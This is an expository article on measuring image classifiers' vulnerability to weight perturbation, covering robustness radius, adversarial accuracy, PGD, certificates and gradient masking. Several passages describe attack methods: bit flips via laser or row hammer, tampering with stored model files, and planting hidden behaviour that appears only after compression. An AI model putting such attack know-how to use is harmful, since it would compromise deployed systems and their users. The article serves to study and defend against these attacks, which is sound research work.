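# Robustness radius and adversarial accuracy as measures of a network's vulnerability to weight perturbation

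## What it means to perturb a network's weights

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the network's outputs match the answers in a set of examples. Perturbing the weights means changing some of them after training, usually by a little. Such changes can be accidental or deliberate, and some do harm that an ordinary test does not detect. For example, a network can still label normal inputs correctly while becoming much easier to fool with slightly altered ones. How serious this harm looks depends a good deal on the measure used.

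### Scores, layers and margin

The networks here are classifiers. A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the label. The scores depend on both the input and the weights, so they are usually written f(x; θ), where θ is the list of all the weights.

The computation runs in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds a constant, the bias, which counts as one more weight. Most networks then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a unit with weights 0.6 and −0.4 and bias 0.1. On the inputs 0.5 and 0.5 it computes 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 and outputs 0.2. On the inputs 0 and 1 the sum is −0.3, so it outputs 0. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep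 Neural Networks*, the central source for the measures discussed here, write a network with L such layers as

x_l = ReLU(W_l x_{l−1} + b_l) for l = 1, …, L, and f(x; θ) = W_{L+1} x_L + b_{L+1}.

Here x_0 is the input, W_l holds the weights of layer l, and b_l holds its biases. The last layer has no ReLU, so scores can be negative. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units adds 1,001,000 weights and biases to the list θ.

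Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, define the margin as the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a photograph of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and −2.0 for "truck", its margin is 0.5. The network's label is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. When the margin is just above zero, a small change to the input x or the weights θ could make a correct label wrong.

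### Counting the size of a change

To call a perturbation small, we need a way to measure its size. Suppose a network has four weights, 0.50, −1.20, 0.80 and 0.10, and someone changes them to 0.53, −1.24, 0.80 and 0.10. The perturbation is the list of differences, (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0), and there are three common ways to measure its size.

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single weight, here 0.04.
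- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, here √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The L0 norm is the number of weights that changed, here 2. (Mathematicians would not call this a norm, but the literature does.)

The choice of norm hardly matters for four weights, but it matters a lot for a million. If each of a million weights changes by 0.01, the L∞ norm of the perturbation is still 0.01, while the L2 norm is 10 and the L0 norm is a million.

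A budget is an upper bound on one of these norms. The input budget ε limits the change to an input, and the weight budget γ limits the change to the weights.

### Where weight changes come from

The most common cause of weight perturbation is compression. To make a network smaller or faster, engineers often store each weight with fewer bits, rounding it to a multiple of some step q. Rounding to the nearest multiple changes nearly every weight slightly, by at most q/2 if the weight lies within the range that the bits cover. Weng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, treat this rounding as a weight perturbation without an adversary. Evans and Tanner extend the point to pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and to low-rank approximation, which replaces a layer's table of weights with a simpler one. They also show that an attacker can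 plant a hidden behaviour in a full-precision network that appears only after somebody compresses it.

Hardware faults are quite different. If a computer stores the weight 0.5 in the standard 32-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. According to *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), one such flip in one weight can make the network's output completely random. Bits sometimes flip on their own, but attackers can also flip them. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to do this. A finely tuned laser can change a chosen bit of a memory chip, and a program can flip bits by accessing one memory location rapidly and repeatedly, a technique called "row hammer". Both techniques take effort for every bit, which is why Zhao and colleagues care about the L0 norm.

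Some networks run on special-purpose physical devices instead of ordinary computers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, count hardware deterioration and background noise in these devices as corruption of the weights. Like rounding, this corruption is spread across the weights, but it is unintentional.

An attacker can also tamper with the weights without a laser, by editing the stored file before anyone loads the network. Duan, Bai and Yang (2026) study this attack in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*. Stored network files pass through cloud storage, shared repositories and automated delivery systems, and Duan and colleagues note that maliciously modified models have already turned up in public repositories. Once an attacker can rewrite the file, changing a million weights is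 about as easy as changing ten, so a limit on the number of changed weights is a poor model of this attacker. A limit on the size of each change is more useful, at least if the attacker wants the new weights to pass for the old ones.

### Adversarial examples and the search for them

Researchers studied perturbations to a network's inputs before perturbations to its weights. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different data, so the effect was not specific to one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the name adversarial examples for inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer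 from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as an altered input that is very close to the original in some norm but gets a wrong answer.

An attacker searches for a small change to the input that raises the loss, the function used in training to measure how badly the network does on an input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method uses this gradient to take a single step, changing every pixel by the maximum allowed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest harmful change. Taking several smaller steps within the same limit works better.

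Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard form of that many-step search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

x^{t+1} = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x^t, y)) ),

where L is the loss, y the correct label and α the step size. The projection Π pulls the result back whenever it leaves the budget. Say a pixel starts at grey level 100, the budget is 8 levels and each step is 3. If the gradient keeps pointing towards brighter, the pixel goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. All the other pixels move at the same time, each with its own sign.

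PGD can fail to find a harmful change that exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images from two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, which is decent evidence that the search does not depend on a lucky starting point. They concede that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. If PGD finds no harmful change to an input, the input is therefore probably safe within the budget, but certainty would require a proof.

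The same search also supplies the usual defence. Adversarial training picks the weights that do best against the worst allowed change:

minimise over θ the average of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y).

The inner maximum is an attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs instead of the clean ones. Mądry and colleagues' best MNIST network kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%. Robustness of this kind is therefore hard to achieve and incomplete, and it is stored in the weights. An attacker who can change the weights may be able to remove it using PGD, by computing the gradient with respect to θ instead of x and projecting onto the weight budget γ instead of ε.

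### From lost accuracy to lost robustness

Research on deliberate weight changes begins with *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017), which *SNIFF* (2020), a later paper on hardware faults, calls seminal. Liu and colleagues proposed two attacks meant to make a network mislabel a given input. One changes a single bias, and the other resembles the fast gradient sign method but alters the network's weights instead of its input. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues forced wrong labels on several chosen images at once while keeping the labels of the others fixed. Their attack lowered overall accuracy by 0.8 percent on MNIST and 1.0 percent on CIFAR, compared with 3.86 and 2.35 percent for the 2017 method, though it could handle only about ten images. In the same year, Rakin, He and Fan set out in *Bit-Flip Attack* to ruin a network's overall accuracy, and did so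 by flipping very few of the bits that store its weights. All of these attacks target labels on unmodified inputs. In 2022, Yu and colleagues instead looked for adversarial parameters, meaning weights close to the trained ones that leave accuracy nearly intact but make the network much less robust to modified inputs. In the conference version of the paper, Yu, Wang and Gao (2023) give as their motive that a user can detect the older attacks because accuracy falls.

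### Four choices behind any measure

Papers in this area often appear to disagree when they have simply measured different things. Four choices account for most of the difference.

Anyone studying perturbations has to choose what to change. Zhao and colleagues stress that changing the weights affects how the network processes every input, whereas changing one input leaves the others alone. It also matters whether the weights change in one layer or several, because changes in an early layer alter the inputs to later layers.

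Measuring the size of a weight perturbation requires choosing a scale as well as a norm. In their experiments with the L∞ norm, Yu and colleagues limit each weight's change in proportion to its size, so γ = 0.1 lets a weight of 2.0 change by up to 0.2 and a weight of 0.01 by only 0.001. An absolute limit of 0.1 would let both weights change by up to 0.1, which is ten times the smaller weight's value.

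Failure also needs a definition. It may mean a wrong label on one image, a rise in the loss over a whole dataset, or a drop in robustness that can't be detected by testing on unmodified images.

Finally, the change may be random or the worst one within the budget, and the two can have very different effects. Sun and colleagues allowed every weight in ResNet-34, an image classifier with 72.5% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs, to move by 0.001. A random change altered accuracy by no more than 0.1 points, while a change along the gradient reduced it to 22.2%. An engineer worried about noisy hardware needs to know the effect of random changes, but someone who downloads a network from a stranger needs to know the effect of the worst one.

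| Work | What moves | Distance | Failure | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | the input | L∞ | wrong label on the modified input | worst-case |
| Weng and colleagues | weights in one layer or several | mainly L∞ | wrong label on an unmodified input | worst-case |
| Sun and colleagues | all weights, or a limited number | a chosen norm, with an optional L0 limit | higher loss on unmodified inputs | worst-case and random |
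| Yu and colleagues | weights first, then inputs | L∞ or L0 for weights, L∞ for inputs in the experiments | less robustness at nearly the same accuracy | worst-case, with random weight changes for comparison |

### Two questions about the same weights

The third choice, what counts as failure, matters most here, because it separates two questions that are easy to run together.

Perturbing a network's weights means changing them within a budget γ while leaving the inputs unmodified, to test whether those inputs keep their labels. Weng and colleagues measure the effect of a weight change "under the original input" and compute a certificate, a proved lower bound on the largest budget under which a label stays the same. Evans and Tanner also keep the input fixed, and derive the smallest weight change that flips its label.

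The second question is how far someone can modify an input before its label fails, after the weights have moved within the same budget in a way that preserves the labels of unmodified inputs. Yu and colleagues answer it with two measures. The robustness radius is the distance one input can move before its label fails, and adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that survive every change within a fixed ε. Both measures describe a network with fixed weights, so assessing vulnerability to weight perturbation requires comparing the value at θ with the value at some nearby θ.

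A toy classifier shows how much the answers can differ. It has two classes and takes images of 1,000 pixels, each between 0 and 1. Class A's score is the sum of the pixels, each multiplied by a weight of 0.001, and class B's score is always 0.3. A grey image from class A, with every pixel at 0.5, scores 0.5 for A, a margin of 0.2 over B.

This network is fragile on the first question, because lowering every weight by slightly more than 0.0004 makes it mislabel the unmodified grey image.

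In a second example, the weights of 500 pixels rise from 0.001 to 0.011 and those of the other 500 fall from 0.001 to −0.009. This change is 25 times the size of the one that would have flipped the grey image's label, but the increases and decreases cancel on that image, so its margin is still 0.2. They also cancel on every image whose two halves are equally bright overall, so accuracy on a test set of such images would not change. Before the change, an attacker had to darken every pixel by 0.2, about 51 of 255 grey levels, to bring the grey image's margin to zero. Afterwards, the attacker can do it by darkening the first half of the pixels by 0.02 and brightening the second half by 0.02, about 5 grey levels. The robustness radius has therefore fallen to a tenth of what it was.

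The toy example overstates the attacker's power in one respect, because a change of 0.01 is ten times the size of the weights it alters. If the budget had been 10% of each weight, as in the proportional scheme above, no change that kept the grey image's margin at 0.2 could have reduced its radius below about 0.18.

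## The robustness radius

Changing the toy classifier's weights cut the grey image's robustness radius to a tenth of its original value. Calculating this took one line of arithmetic because the classifier's scores are linear in the pixels. An exact calculation is usually infeasible for a network with several ReLU layers, so researchers either compute lower and upper bounds on the radius or estimate it.

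### Definition

Yu and colleagues define the robustness radius of an input x, with correct label y, as

r(x; θ) = max{ s ≥ 0 : the network labels x′ as y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ s }.

The robustness radius is a worst-case measure because the network must label every input within it correctly. If it mislabels a single input at distance 0.01 from x, the radius cannot exceed 0.01, even if it labels all the others out to distance 0.5 correctly. If it mislabels x itself, the radius is zero.

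The radius depends on the norm. With the toy classifier's original weights, the grey image has an L∞ radius of 0.2. Darkening every pixel by 0.2 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 6.3, which is the L2 radius. An attacker who wants to change as few pixels as possible can turn about 400 of them black, so the L0 radius is about 400.

The radius also depends on whether the modified input has to be a valid image. Suppose the image is all white, with every pixel at 1, and the toy's altered weights give it a margin of 0.7. If pixels could go above 1, the attacker would darken the first half by 0.07 and brighten the second half by the same amount. Because white pixels can't get any brighter, the attacker can change only the first half and must darken it by about 0.127, which nearly doubles the radius.

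Some work, such as *RAT* (2025), a paper on detecting a classifier's mistakes, measures the distance to any change of label, whether or not the original label was correct. This makes sense for detecting mistakes because the correct label of a new input is unknown. An image of a cat that the network firmly labels "dog" can have a large radius under this definition, but its radius is zero under Yu and colleagues' rule, so a network that loses accuracy automatically loses some robustness.

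### Upper bounds from attacks

Finding the radius requires finding the smallest change δ that makes the network mislabel x + δ. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, describe this problem as typically non-convex and therefore intractable. The mislabeled inputs can form many separate regions around x, so a search that reaches the edge of one region may miss a closer one in another direction. Exhaustive search is also infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and testing every combination of just their minimum and maximum allowed settings would take 2³⁰⁷² tests.

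Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the robustness radius. If an attack finds an input at distance 0.03 that the network misclassifies, the radius is at most 0.03. Minimum-norm attacks, unlike PGD, search for the smallest such distance.

A recent example is *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025), an attack designed for the L0 norm. Minimising the number of changed values is NP-hard, and a count has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces the count with a smooth formula. A value that changes by δ contributes δ²/(δ² + 0.001), which is 0.996 for a change of 0.5 and 0.09 for a change of 0.01. The attack then follows the gradient of the sum of a penalty that is positive until the label is wrong and the smoothed count divided by the number of input values. After each step it resets the smallest changes to zero, resetting more while the image is mislabelled and fewer when the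 correct label returns. In one illustration, the network still labelled a frog photograph correctly when the attack had changed 2,813 values. The attack then reached a version with 1,381 changes, which the network labelled "chameleon", and finally one with 52.

The choice of attack can greatly affect the estimated radius. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, Cinà and colleagues report a median of 11 changed values for their own attack and 24, 26 and 63 for three others, all of which succeeded on practically every image. Using only the attack with a median of 63 would give an estimate nearly six times the one from the best attack. A further attack found a failing input for only 14.7% of the images. Its median was infinite because Cinà and colleagues count an unsuccessful search as an infinite distance. When they started the same attack from an image that was already misclassified, it succeeded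 every time, with a median of 16.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine many attacks and keep the smallest distance any of them finds for each input. This distance is an upper bound on the true radius. Adding an attack can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged, but how far it lies above the true radius remains unknown.

A fixed-budget attack can also estimate the radius. The method in *RAT* doubles the budget until the attack changes the label, then repeatedly halves the remaining interval. If the attack fails at 1 and 2 grey levels but succeeds at 4, the next budget is 3. The success at 4 shows that the radius is at most 4, but the failure at 2 doesn't prove that the radius is larger than 2, because the single-step fast gradient sign method used here may have missed a perturbation within that budget that changes the label.

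### Lower bounds from certificates

A certificate proves that there is no failing input within some distance. Hein and Andriushchenko start from a simple fact: if the margin is m and cannot fall faster than K per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero before distance m/K. The limit K has to hold at every point on the way, not just at x. So they draw a ball of radius R around x, take K(R) to be the steepest possible fall anywhere in the ball, and certify the distance

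α = max over R > 0 of min{ R, m / K(R) }.

The minimum with R is needed because K(R) bounds the slope only inside the ball of radius R. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and K(R) is 5 for R = 0.02, 8 for R = 0.05 and 12.5 for R = 0.1. For the smallest ball, the ratio of margin to K(R) is 0.5/5 = 0.1, but the certified radius is capped at R = 0.02. For the middle ball, the ratio is 0.5/8 = 0.0625, so the certified radius is again R, now 0.05. For the largest ball, the ratio is below R, and the certified radius is 0.5/12.5 = 0.04. The middle ball is best here because a larger R raises the cap but may bring in steeper slopes. With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own margin and its own K(R), and the smallest ratio is used.

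K(R) is difficult to compute because the proof needs a guaranteed limit on the slope at every point of the ball. Hein and Andriushchenko derive one for networks with a single hidden layer, using a smooth version of ReLU because their theorem requires a continuous gradient. They say that the technique extends to more layers but that the computation required grows rapidly. A single limit for the whole input space would take much less computation, since it is computed only once per network. In their experiments, though, the limits for individual balls gave guarantees up to eight times larger.

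Later methods have not removed the problem for deep networks. Yu and colleagues note that the proved bounds usually shrink exponentially with depth and are very small for the deep networks used in practice. Randomised smoothing, one of the methods they list, instead certifies the majority label that the network gives to many noisy copies of an input. This guarantee is useful if the user deploys the majority vote, but it does not bound the radius of the network itself.

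Proving that a weight change has shrunk a robustness radius requires a lower bound from a certificate for the original weights and an upper bound from an attack on the new ones. If the certificate guarantees a radius of at least 0.010 before the change and an attack finds a failing input at distance 0.004 afterwards, the radius has fallen by at least 60%. Two attack results, such as 0.020 before and 0.004 after, are weaker evidence because the first attack may have missed a failing input at 0.003.

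### The linearised radius

Because the exact radius is so hard to get, Yu and colleagues also use an estimate that needs no search. Write m_l(x) = f_y(x; θ) − f_l(x; θ) for the margin over one particular wrong class l. Close to x, the margin is roughly linear in the change δ:

m_l(x + δ) ≈ m_l(x) + ∇m_l(x) · δ.

The attacker wants the last term to be as negative as possible. If δ has a p-norm of at most s, the lowest value the term can reach is −s‖∇m_l(x)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, and the gradient's q-norm is the most that a perturbation with a p-norm of 1 can lower the term. For example, an input might have two values, with a margin of 0.7 and a margin gradient of (3, −4).

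| Norm of the input budget | Most damaging use of one unit | Fall in margin per unit | Distance at which the margin reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | change both values by the full amount | 3 + 4 = 7 (L1 norm of the gradient) | 0.10 |
| L2 | move straight down the slope | √(3² + 4²) = 5 (L2 norm) | 0.14 |
| L1 | spend everything on the steeper value | 4 (L∞ norm) | 0.175 |

Setting the approximate margin to zero and taking the worst wrong class gives the linearised radius:

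r_lin(x; θ) = min over l ≠ y of m_l(x) / ‖∇m_l(x)‖_q,

with the value zero if the network mislabels x. The class that decides need not be the runner-up. In the earlier example, the cat photograph led "dog" by 0.5 and "truck" by 6.1. If the two gradients had L1 norms of 5 and 122, the ratios would be 0.1 for "dog" and 0.05 for "truck", so "truck" would set the linearised radius in the L∞ norm.

Dividing by the gradient also makes the measure insensitive to the scale of the scores. Doubling all the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any label. It also doubles the gradients, so the linearised radius stays the same. The network would wrongly appear twice as robust if measured by the raw margin.

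Yu and colleagues take this formula from Hein and Andriushchenko, whose certificate has the same numerator but divides by the largest gradient anywhere in the ball. Using only the gradient at x makes the calculation fast, but the result is no longer guaranteed.

The linearised radius is exact if every margin is linear throughout the ball of that radius and the pixel limits have no effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that for a linear classifier with two classes, the radius is exactly the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. When the pixel limits do have an effect, the formula underestimates the radius, giving 0.07 instead of 0.127 for the white image. Hein and Andriushchenko show how to solve the linear problem with those limits included, using little extra computation.

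A ReLU network's scores are linear functions of the input within any region where no unit switches between zero and positive output. The unit described earlier, with weights 0.6 and −0.4, bias 0.1 and both inputs at 0.5, has a sum of 0.2 before the ReLU. Changing each input by 0.2 in the worse direction brings that sum to zero, so this unit puts one edge of the region at an L∞ distance of 0.2. A large network has many such edges, and the nearest one limits how far the linear formula holds. The linearised radius is exact if it is smaller than the distance to that edge; if it is larger, that distance is a lower bound on the true radius. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) builds on this by training networks to have larger linear regions, and finds the exact smallest harmful change for a fraction of the test images even on large networks.

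### Two ways the estimate fails

Outside the linear region, the linearised radius can be too small or too large. Two small networks show this, each with a single input t and two hidden ReLU units. Both are evaluated at t = 0, where each has a margin of 1.

The first network has the margin

m(t) = 1.1 − 100·ReLU(t + 0.001) + 100·ReLU(t − 0.001).

As t increases from 0, the margin falls at a rate of 100 until t = 0.001, then stays at 0.9. As t decreases from 0, the margin rises to 1.1 and stays there. The linearised radius is 1/100 = 0.01, but the true radius is infinite because the margin never reaches zero.

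The second network has the margin

m(t) = 1 − 2000·ReLU(t − 0.001) + 2000·ReLU(t − 0.002).

This margin is flat at t = 0, so its gradient there is zero and the linearised radius is infinite. The margin starts to fall steeply just past t = 0.001 and crosses zero at t = 0.0015, which is the true radius.

Errors in the linearised radius, in either direction, matter more when the weights move. A weight change that steepens the margin at x without bringing any failing input closer shrinks the linearised radius but leaves the true radius unchanged. This is relevant to the existence proof for deep networks, which relies on a version of the linearised radius. A weight change that flattens the margin at x can make a fragile network look safe.

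### Gradient masking

Flattening of this kind is a form of gradient masking. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, uses the term for any defence that defeats attack algorithms by making the gradient useless, for example by making it tiny, too noisy or point the wrong way. The harmful inputs still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads an attack to them.

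His example rounds each pixel up to the next multiple of 1/255 before passing the image to an ordinary network. Images stored in the usual 256 grey levels are unchanged by the rounding, so any such image that the original network misclassifies is still misclassified. But the rounding function is constant between its jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every input and the linearised radius there is infinite.

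Goodfellow also draws a continuous version in which each jump becomes a ramp a fifth as wide as the step. For a network with one input, this barely changes the true radius, but the linearised radius becomes unlimited at the four in five points that lie on a flat part. The remaining points lie on a ramp five times as steep as the original slope, and there the linearised radius drops to about a fifth of its former value.

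Goodfellow criticised CLEVER, a score that estimates the steepest slope near an input by sampling gradients at random points around it. Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate needs a proved limit on that slope, and Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that sampling many points will probably escape a region where only the local gradient is masked, but accepts that layers without a usable gradient, such as rounding, need separate treatment. The linearised radius is less protected against gradient masking than CLEVER because it depends on the gradient at a single point.

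Masking can be unintentional. Goodfellow points out that some units can saturate so completely that the computer rounds their gradient to zero, and that a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether this has happened. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) cites an earlier finding that adversarial training with a single-step attack can produce a network for which a linear approximation of the loss is unreliable. It also treats masking as a matter of degree, which seems right for the linearised radius, because a gradient that is a tenth of its proper size makes the estimate ten times too large without looking suspicious.

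Gradient masking also hampers PGD and most minimum-norm attacks, which follow gradients. The effect on them is more limited, because a hampered attack returns a loose upper bound on the radius or none, and any bound it returns is still valid.

### Averaging over a dataset

To describe a whole network, Yu and colleagues average the linearised radius over the distribution D of inputs. In practice they use a finite set T:

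R_lin(θ) = E_{x∼D}[ r_lin(x; θ) ] ≈ (1/|T|) · Σ_{x∈T} r_lin(x; θ).

The experiments use the L1 norm of the gradient because they allow L∞ changes to the input. Misclassified inputs count as zero in the average radius. If a network has 80% accuracy and an average radius of 0.04, its correctly classified inputs have an average radius of 0.05. A fall in the overall average can therefore come from lower accuracy, smaller radii, or both.

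The average also doesn't show how the radii are spread. A network where every input has a radius of 0.03 has the same average as one where nine inputs in ten have a radius of 0.001 and the tenth has 0.291, but the second network is far easier to attack on most inputs. This would be a problem even if the average were computed from true radii, in which case it would equal the area under the curve of adversarial accuracy against ε.

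Linearisation can also produce an enormous radius where the margin is nearly flat, and one such value can distort the average. Suppose 9,999 test images have a linearised radius of 0.02 and one has 500. The average is then about 0.07, more than three times the typical value. The 500 must be an artefact, because the L∞ distance between two images with pixels from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1, but it cannot be detected from the average alone. A single gradient of exactly zero makes the average infinite. The median would barely change in either case.

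Yu and colleagues' own networks show how much this can matter, even before any weight attack. They adversarially trained two image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet56, on CIFAR-10. The average linearised radius was 0.0770 for VGG19 and 0.0194 for ResNet56, or about 20 and 5 grey levels, which makes VGG19 look four times as robust. Yet under a PGD attack with a budget of 8 grey levels, VGG19 classified 45% of inputs correctly and ResNet56 classified 49% correctly. A minority of VGG19's images may have very large radii, or its margins may flatten out near the inputs and inflate the estimate. We cannot tell from the two averages which explanation is right.

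## Adversarial accuracy and how it relates to the radius

The PGD attack that put VGG19 slightly behind ResNet56 measured adversarial accuracy, at an input budget of 8 grey levels.

### Definition

For a network with weights θ and inputs drawn from a distribution D, Yu and colleagues define the adversarial accuracy at ε as

A(θ; ε) = P_{x∼D}[ r(x; θ) ≥ ε ].

The adversarial accuracy A(θ; ε) is the probability that a randomly drawn input withstands every change of size up to ε. If 4,700 of the 10,000 images in a test set have a radius of at least 8/255, the adversarial accuracy at 8/255 is 47%. Many researchers call this robust accuracy, or report the remaining 53% as the robust error.

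The budget ε must be positive, because a mislabelled input has a radius of 0 and would pass a test that required a radius of at least 0. For a tiny positive ε, nearly all correctly labelled inputs pass and no mislabelled ones do. Adversarial accuracy therefore starts at ordinary accuracy and stays the same or falls as ε grows.

### The curve behind both measures

A plot of adversarial accuracy against ε shows the whole distribution of radii. Adversarial accuracy at ε is the share of inputs with a radius of at least ε, so the drop between two values of ε is the share with a radius between them. For example, if adversarial accuracy is 62% at 2/255 and 47% at 8/255, then 15% of inputs have a radius of at least 2/255 but less than 8/255.

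*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing measurements at a single budget with curves of this kind. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) used them to compare trained networks. They plot the share of inputs that fail, so their curves rise as the budget grows, while the ones described here fall.

The mean radius is the area under the curve. To see why, take one input with radius r and draw a function of ε that is 1 as long as ε ≤ r and 0 afterwards. The area under it is r. Averaging these functions over all inputs turns the 1s and 0s into the share of inputs that survive, which gives

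E[ r(x; θ) ] = ∫₀^∞ P[ r(x; θ) ≥ ε ] dε = ∫₀^∞ A(θ; ε) dε.

On a test set of n inputs, each input contributes a horizontal strip of height 1/n, with length equal to its robustness radius r. Stacking the strips with the longest at the bottom gives the curve of adversarial accuracy against perturbation size, traced by the strips' right ends.

Adversarial accuracy at one ε is the height of this curve at one point, while the mean radius is the area under all of it. Neither number determines the other, but the mean does limit the height. Because the curve never rises, it is at least A(θ; ε) all the way from 0 to ε, so the area is at least ε · A(θ; ε). Dividing by ε gives a case of Markov's inequality:

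A(θ; ε) ≤ E[ r(x; θ) ] / ε.

A network with a mean radius of 2/255 can therefore have an adversarial accuracy of at most 25% at 8/255. If a weight change drives the mean radius towards zero, adversarial accuracy at every fixed budget also goes to zero. The reverse does not hold, since adversarial accuracy at 8/255 can be zero while the mean radius is just below 8/255. The inequality also holds only for true radii. An average of linearised radii does not bound adversarial accuracy, because it can be tiny while the true radii are large.

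### Two networks and ten inputs

Suppose we test two networks, A and B, on the same ten inputs and measure radii in units of 1/255. Network A has a radius of 9 on five inputs and 0 on the other five. Network B has a radius of 7 on all ten.

| Input budget ε (units of 1/255) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 7 | 50% | 100% |
| above 7, up to 9 | 50% | 0% |
| above 9 | 0% | 0% |
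| Mean radius (area under the curve) | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 1 × 7 = 7 |

At ε = 8, A has an adversarial accuracy of 50% and B has 0%. At ε = 6, A still has 50% but B has 100%. B also has the larger mean radius, 7 compared with 4.5 for A.

Both rankings are correct, because they apply to different attackers. An attacker who can change every pixel by 8 grey levels fools B on all ten inputs, whereas A still classifies five correctly. With only 6 grey levels, the attacker can't fool B on any input, while A misclassifies five even without an attack. The mean radius gives every budget equal weight. If the attacker's budget were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the expected share of inputs classified correctly would be 45% for A and 70% for B. The mean is therefore a sensible comparison when the budget is unknown, but a poor one when it is known to be 8.

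The same thing can happen to a single network when its weights move. Suppose network B's weights change so that five inputs now have a radius of 1 and the other five have a radius of 13. All ten labels are still correct and the mean radius is still 7. Adversarial accuracy falls from 100% to 50% at ε = 6, but rises from 0% to 50% at ε = 8. Whether the weight change made the network more vulnerable therefore depends on the budget chosen.

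### Crossing curves in trained networks

Risse and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur for any two sets of budgets with no budget in common. For each such pair of sets, they construct a distribution of inputs and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every budget in the first set and the other has the lower robust error at every budget in the second.

The ranking of real networks can also change with the perturbation budget. Risse and colleagues attacked small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained by different methods. The adversarially trained network had an adversarial accuracy of 62% at 1/255, 32% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255. A network trained on a loss that bounds the worst case had 57%, 43% and 27% at the same budgets. Among the four networks trained for robustness, the adversarially trained one ranked first at 1/255, third at 4/255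 and last at 8/255, though it was only one percentage point behind the next network at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range researchers normally use for this dataset.

Changing the norm can also reverse which of two networks is more robust. In one comparison, the network that was more robust to L∞ changes of up to 2/255 was less robust to L2 changes of up to 0.1.

A training method can also score well at a fixed budget ε by raising the radii of failing inputs to just above ε, without making the network much more robust. Risse and colleagues found that their accuracy curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images) change slope near the training budget, and suggest that this effect may be the cause. Reporting the whole curve would reveal the problem but not prevent it. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues surveyed from three conferences in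 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results at only one budget.

### Estimating it with attacks and certificates

Attacks give upper bounds on adversarial accuracy and certificates give lower bounds, as they do for the radius. The upper bound is the share of inputs the network still classifies correctly under an attack, and a stronger attack can only lower it. The lower bound, known as certified accuracy, is the share of inputs with a certified radius of at least ε. If an attack causes misclassification on 40 of 100 inputs and a certificate covers 35, adversarial accuracy is between 35% and 60%, and the remaining 25 inputs are undecided.

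Yu and colleagues use PGD. Most leaderboard figures now come from AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. An input counts as a survivor only if all four attacks fail on it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

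- Auto-PGD raises the usual training loss, cross-entropy, and accepts any wrong label.
- A second version of Auto-PGD aims at particular wrong labels. Its loss is a ratio of score differences, so multiplying all the scores by ten does not affect it.
- FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, also aims at particular labels but looks for the smallest change that works.
- Square Attack tries random changes and looks only at the resulting scores.

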